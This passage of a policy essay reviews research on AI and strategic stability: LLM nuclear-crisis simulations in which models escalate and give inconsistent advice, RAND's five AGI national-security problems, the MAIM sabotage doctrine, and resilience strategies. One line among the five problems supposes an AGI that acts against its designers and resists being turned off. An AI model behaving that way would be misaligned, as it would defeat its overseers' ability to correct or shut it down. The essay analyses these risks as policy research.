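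This argument depends on the technology maturing in peacetime, before anyone has to rely on it. That has not happened with military AI in general. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran. The argument also assumes that a system stays the same long enough for its users to learn its faults. AI companies now replace their leading models so often that users could have to start learning a new model's faults before they had finished learning those of the last one.

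### Sharing the adviser with the rival

The most optimistic proposal in the 2018 study is "radical transparency", or giving the rival a copy of the algorithm that advises on escalation. The rival could then see which actions would lead to a recommendation to escalate. Geist and Lohn suggest this might make miscalculation nearly impossible.

RAND's researchers see two risks if a rival obtains a copy of an AI adviser's algorithm. The rival could do anything just short of the threshold at which the AI would advise using nuclear weapons, and it could study the copy for ways to fool the original. They argue that the owner should assume the rival will obtain the algorithm anyway, and should not use one that is unsafe in enemy hands. They borrow this principle from cryptography, where it works well because security depends on a short secret key that the owner can change. An AI adviser has no such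 key, and a rival with a copy could test inputs on it for months. To exploit the copy, however, the rival would have to trust that it was the version in use and that leaders would follow its advice.

### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a wargame about a conventional conflict. Players could choose how autonomous their forces were, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. One exploratory game can reveal such a problem but not how often it would occur. The game also concerned machines that act rather than advise, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects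 of AI advice.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The games varied how much AI a rival great power had, and players were uncertain about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on players' strategy. That is some evidence against Geist and Lohn's view that beliefs about a rival's AI can themselves be destabilising. However, a general impression that a rival uses a lot of AI is much less frightening than a belief that it can find all of one's missiles.

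### Language models in nuclear crises

Since 2018, general-purpose language models have become good enough to play a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

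Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew.

Deadlines made a large difference to the results. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. These percentages rest on very few games, but they matter because an AI adviser that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline might behave differently when missiles appeared to be minutes away. Every game produced a winner, which may have rewarded escalation more than a real nuclear crisis would.

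Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asking models for advice in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a statement that the country's survival was at stake. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

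Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of escalation responses. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of responses (for ERNIE) and 23 per cent (for GLM). This combined share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some countries' real doctrines threaten early nuclear use. The extra sentences mattered less, adding at most about 8 percentage points.

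The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A leader could therefore keep asking until the model gave the preferred answer. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, asking three times gives a 49 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Operators could make the answers more uniform by changing a setting that controls randomness, but that would hide the model's uncertainty without improving its advice. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, as Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

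Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so the results can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The multiple-choice format also restricted the models' answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

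These simulations can reveal faults in a model before anyone relies on it, such as sensitivity to deadlines or unstable advice, but they can't show what a leader would do with the advice. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might accept it because the system's recent advice had been right. To find out, researchers would need to give the same crisis to people with and without an AI adviser, and include cases in which the adviser is wrong. Even then, players might act differently from real leaders because they would know that no cities were at risk.

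### Present practice

Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers, but the department is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would also rely on ordinary intelligence reports, which AI may have helped to write.

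In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all but North Korea and Israel, have now made a commitment of this kind. A government could keep this commitment and still follow an AI adviser's recommendation every time. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more relevant measure, a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems that would examine how well people and AI perform together.

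## How did RAND's question change when it turned to AGI?

RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the initiative's key question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. Geist and Lohn had asked whether AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. The new question covers much more than nuclear war, but it is about what one government should do, so the answers are mostly advice to Washington.

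Jim Mitre, who heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and his colleague Joel Predd treat AGI as a credible possibility without forecasting when it will arrive. They do so because a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready if AGI came. Geist and Lohn, by contrast, had left superintelligence out of their study.

### The five problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a paper that divides the dangers of AGI into five problems. The following month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee:

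- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon and a large first-mover advantage, meaning the lead in power that the first country to obtain a technology gains over its rivals.
- Systemic shifts. As armed forces adopt AGI, it might change what wins wars, for example whether precision matters more than numbers. Countries that adapted well would gain influence.
- Empowered nonexperts. AGI might guide untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.
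- Artificial entities. An AGI might act independently, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability. The race to build AGI might itself start a war.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds and exploits so many weaknesses in a rival's networks that the rival can't launch a cyberattack in return. The term is adapted from nuclear strategy, where a "splendid first strike" means a disarming strike. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans.

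The comparison with nuclear war is imperfect because a country that has lost its cyberweapons can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless the attack also disables the systems that control them. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that an AGI much better at attacking networks would presumably be much better at defending them too, so the net effect would be unclear if both sides had AGI. The danger is therefore greatest when only one side has it, which is why the race to develop it matters.

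Fearon also answers Mitre and Predd directly. He argues that neither new weapons nor faster economic growth would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the United States has less reason to take extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. He worries more about individuals who might use AGI to make infectious pathogens. His argument should be more reassuring to a government that fears invasion than to one that fears losing its place as a leading power.

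On instability, Mitre returns to the main theme of the 2018 study. He says governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and how much it would help whoever got it first, could matter as much as the technology. A misjudgement could lead to a pre-emptive attack or an arms build-up. The fear in 2018 was of a system that might find a country's launchers, whereas now it is of a research programme that might produce something dangerous. Such a programme is harder to judge from outside because even its own researchers don't know what it will produce.

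RAND has some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage affects decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that being first gave an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, the exercises didn't assign beliefs at random, and people who favour aggressive policies may simply be more inclined to think that coming first is decisive. RAND has also built a mathematical model of the race, in which countries decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against perceived risks such as loss of control of an AGI or war between great powers.

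In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that solving one of the five problems can make another worse. His own advice to the government is an example. In a video that accompanied the Senate testimony, he recommended that officials learn about the technology, plan for emergencies and look for military uses, including possible paths to a wonder weapon. That search might protect the United States from surprise, but a rival that learned of it would have more reason to fear an American bid for dominance.

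### What changed and what stayed the same

| | 2018 study | Work on AGI from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | The balance of power, public safety and human control of AI |
| Kind of AI | Better than people at some tasks, but still makes mistakes | Matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks |
| Time horizon | Up to 2040 | Possibly within a few years, though authors disagree |
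| Who acts | Governments | Governments, companies, individuals and perhaps AI systems |
| Why beliefs matter | A country that thinks a rival can find its launchers may strike first or build more weapons | A country that thinks a rival is about to win the race may attack or build more weapons |

The change in who acts probably matters most for policy. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a news item about the earlier study, attributed the danger to AI's "potential to encourage humans to take potentially apocalyptic risks". In the later work, an AI system might itself be the danger. Companies also matter more because they, rather than governments, are developing the technology.

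In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore include companies in their arms control proposal. They share the pessimism expressed at the 2017 workshops about a treaty on AI itself, because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see both sides' secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies, which would require military systems to use distinct hardware or other markers that rivals could recognise. Companies would join to keep access to government customers and other profitable markets. It is less clear why a military that gained from disguising its AI would cooperate.

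RAND says it started the AGI programme independently and pays for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. It names eight people and organisations that made or recommended these gifts: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND states that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Some of them, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Their gifts may help explain why RAND studies AGI so much, even if they don't affect its conclusions. For the earlier study, RAND (2018) noted that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

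### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written outside RAND, draws on the Cold War for a way to keep a race to AGI from starting a war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang is an AI executive. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which countries deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

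*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the reasoning in more detail. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Rivals couldn't rely on its promises not to do so. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all of the research needed to build better AI. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project, and they could do so because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in the training of a model and escalate to physical attacks.

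Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the idea in March 2025. Mazarr's early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections. One is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That seems to me the wrong test of credibility.

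A saboteur could delay one leading project without hitting every target. But the victim could try again, and it would protect its next attempt better.

RAND's researchers also doubt that either side would know when to attack, because intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable and there is no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, is a usable threshold, since most projections leave months or years between its start and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. However, everyone would notice a grid failure, while a recursion would happen inside a company's computers, where AI's share of the research might rise from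 half to nearly all without a clear starting point.

Another objection is that a country may race anyway, since giving up its AI programme would hurt it about as much as losing it to sabotage. It might also finish before its rivals attack, and then be able to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still help by pushing the country towards less risky methods, forcing it to spend money on protection and revealing its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This would help much less than preventing the race, although they doubt that any country would continue whatever the consequences.

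The RAND authors most fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed steps of escalation, talks and verification. They are right that rivals would be tempted to sabotage each other even without a doctrine. But a credible threat requires preparation, such as planting malware in the rival's data centres, and a rival that found the malware during a crisis might think an attack had begun.

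Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison omits the hardest part of the problem, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

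The two sides also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Under MAD, cities were exposed and retaliatory forces were protected. MAIM's supporters would treat data centres like the cities, so they warn against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. RAND's authors would rather protect data centres, as retaliatory forces were protected under MAD. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version of the exposed approach, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

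### Mueller on preventing an attack

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is about preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. He argues that the AGI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to fight and deterrence then failed. Most writing on the subject deals with the reason to fight, so he concentrates on deterrence. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but thinks leaders' beliefs about it matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

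He describes three broad ways for a country to discourage an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them, for instance by hiding, hardening or duplicating them. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rival, perhaps by sharing technology or being open about its research, so that the rival has less to fear from leaving the projects alone.

A simple inequality, which is not Mueller's, shows how these fit together. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's project has a probability p of succeeding and would do harm L if it did. The leader also thinks an attack would stop the project with probability s, but would bring harm C on the leader's own side. Attacking looks worthwhile if s × p × L is greater than C. Let L be 100, C be 30 and s be 90 per cent. If the leader gives the project a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit of attacking is 18, which is less than C, so the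 leader holds back. At 40 per cent the benefit is 36, and the leader attacks, even though nothing about the project has changed. Protection lowers s, threats of retaliation raise C, and reassurance lowers L.

Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker has little to lose. If C is only 2, the leader who sees a 20 per cent chance would attack even with a method that works only 15 per cent of the time, since the expected benefit is 3. Mueller makes the same point and notes that a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI in return may not help, because a country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker AI to damage its rival's stronger one.

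The approaches can also conflict, because a country can't both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Exposing them would be difficult for the United States in any case, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is privately owned. Mueller favours measures that protect AI without threatening anyone, such as backup capacity and better ways to identify a saboteur. He also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do, though he admits that the US government has less influence over such expectations than companies that want to attract investors.

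Mueller is fairly optimistic that a major war can be avoided, because its costs are so plainly high. China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In July 2025, Mueller, Mitre and two colleagues published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Mitre's warning about instability is therefore best read as describing a danger worth preparing for rather than as a prediction.

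### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make society harder to damage, by protecting data centres, power supplies and other infrastructure, and by preparing to keep working after an attack. It would also preserve enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

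The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and new products would need factories, so a lead in AI might take years to become a lead in power. He finds no sign that either government yet expects a sudden defeat. He says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

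Mazarr concedes that this could change if one side came to see a single decisive threshold ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would be such a threshold, so much of their dispute with Mazarr is about how fast AI will improve. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the speed, promises of restraint would be least convincing when they were most needed. Resilience would still be useful, because it limits the damage from an attack whatever its cause.

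Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) propose a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The name recalls the nuclear strategy of "riding out" an attack before retaliating, which spares leaders from having to launch on a warning that might be false. Likewise, a country that could survive a rival's lead in AI would have less reason to attack before the rival gained it. Planning for this is harder because nobody knows what weapons AGI would produce, whereas Cold War planners at least knew what their silos and submarines had to survive.

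### Where RAND's authors differ

RAND's researchers agree that the transition to AGI could be dangerous but disagree about how much time there will be to adapt. *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI*, a recent RAND essay, proposes that the United States and its rivals may need to build security arrangements in advance, whereas freedom of action was taken for granted in the nuclear era. The Cold War record gives some support to this view. The United States first used nuclear weapons in 1945 but did not send its first ballistic missile submarine on patrol until 1960. If AGI changed the balance of power in two or three years, a defence that took fifteen years to develop would come too late. The slower transition Mazarr describes would leave more room for trial and error.

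Analysts also disagree about whether the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to be first to AGI. Mitre's own testimony partly supports this view, citing historical evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If it is right, a country that falls behind can catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

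The outside experts whom RAND commissioned disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps, in the volume she co-wrote, argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but competition gives each side reasons to be secretive.

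Geist's work has moved in the same direction as RAND's. He and four colleagues wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and a global security system stable enough to let them build it. In 2018 Geist and Lohn studied stability because its failure could lead to nuclear war. In the 2026 paper, stability also matters because it gives people time to work out how to live alongside AI, a problem that would remain even if no country ever attacked another.

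RAND's most recent strategy paper leaves the main disputes open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes its recommendation as "Freedom of Action", meaning that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. The paper compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt and faster development. One resembles MAIM, but the United States would also stop its own most advanced work while preventing, and if necessary destroying, foreign programmes. The paper lists five uncertainties that should guide the choice, including whether any country could gain a decisive advantage from AI. Trying to gain that advantage first might make sense if it is possible, but if it isn't, a government could start a war to prevent something that was never going to happen.
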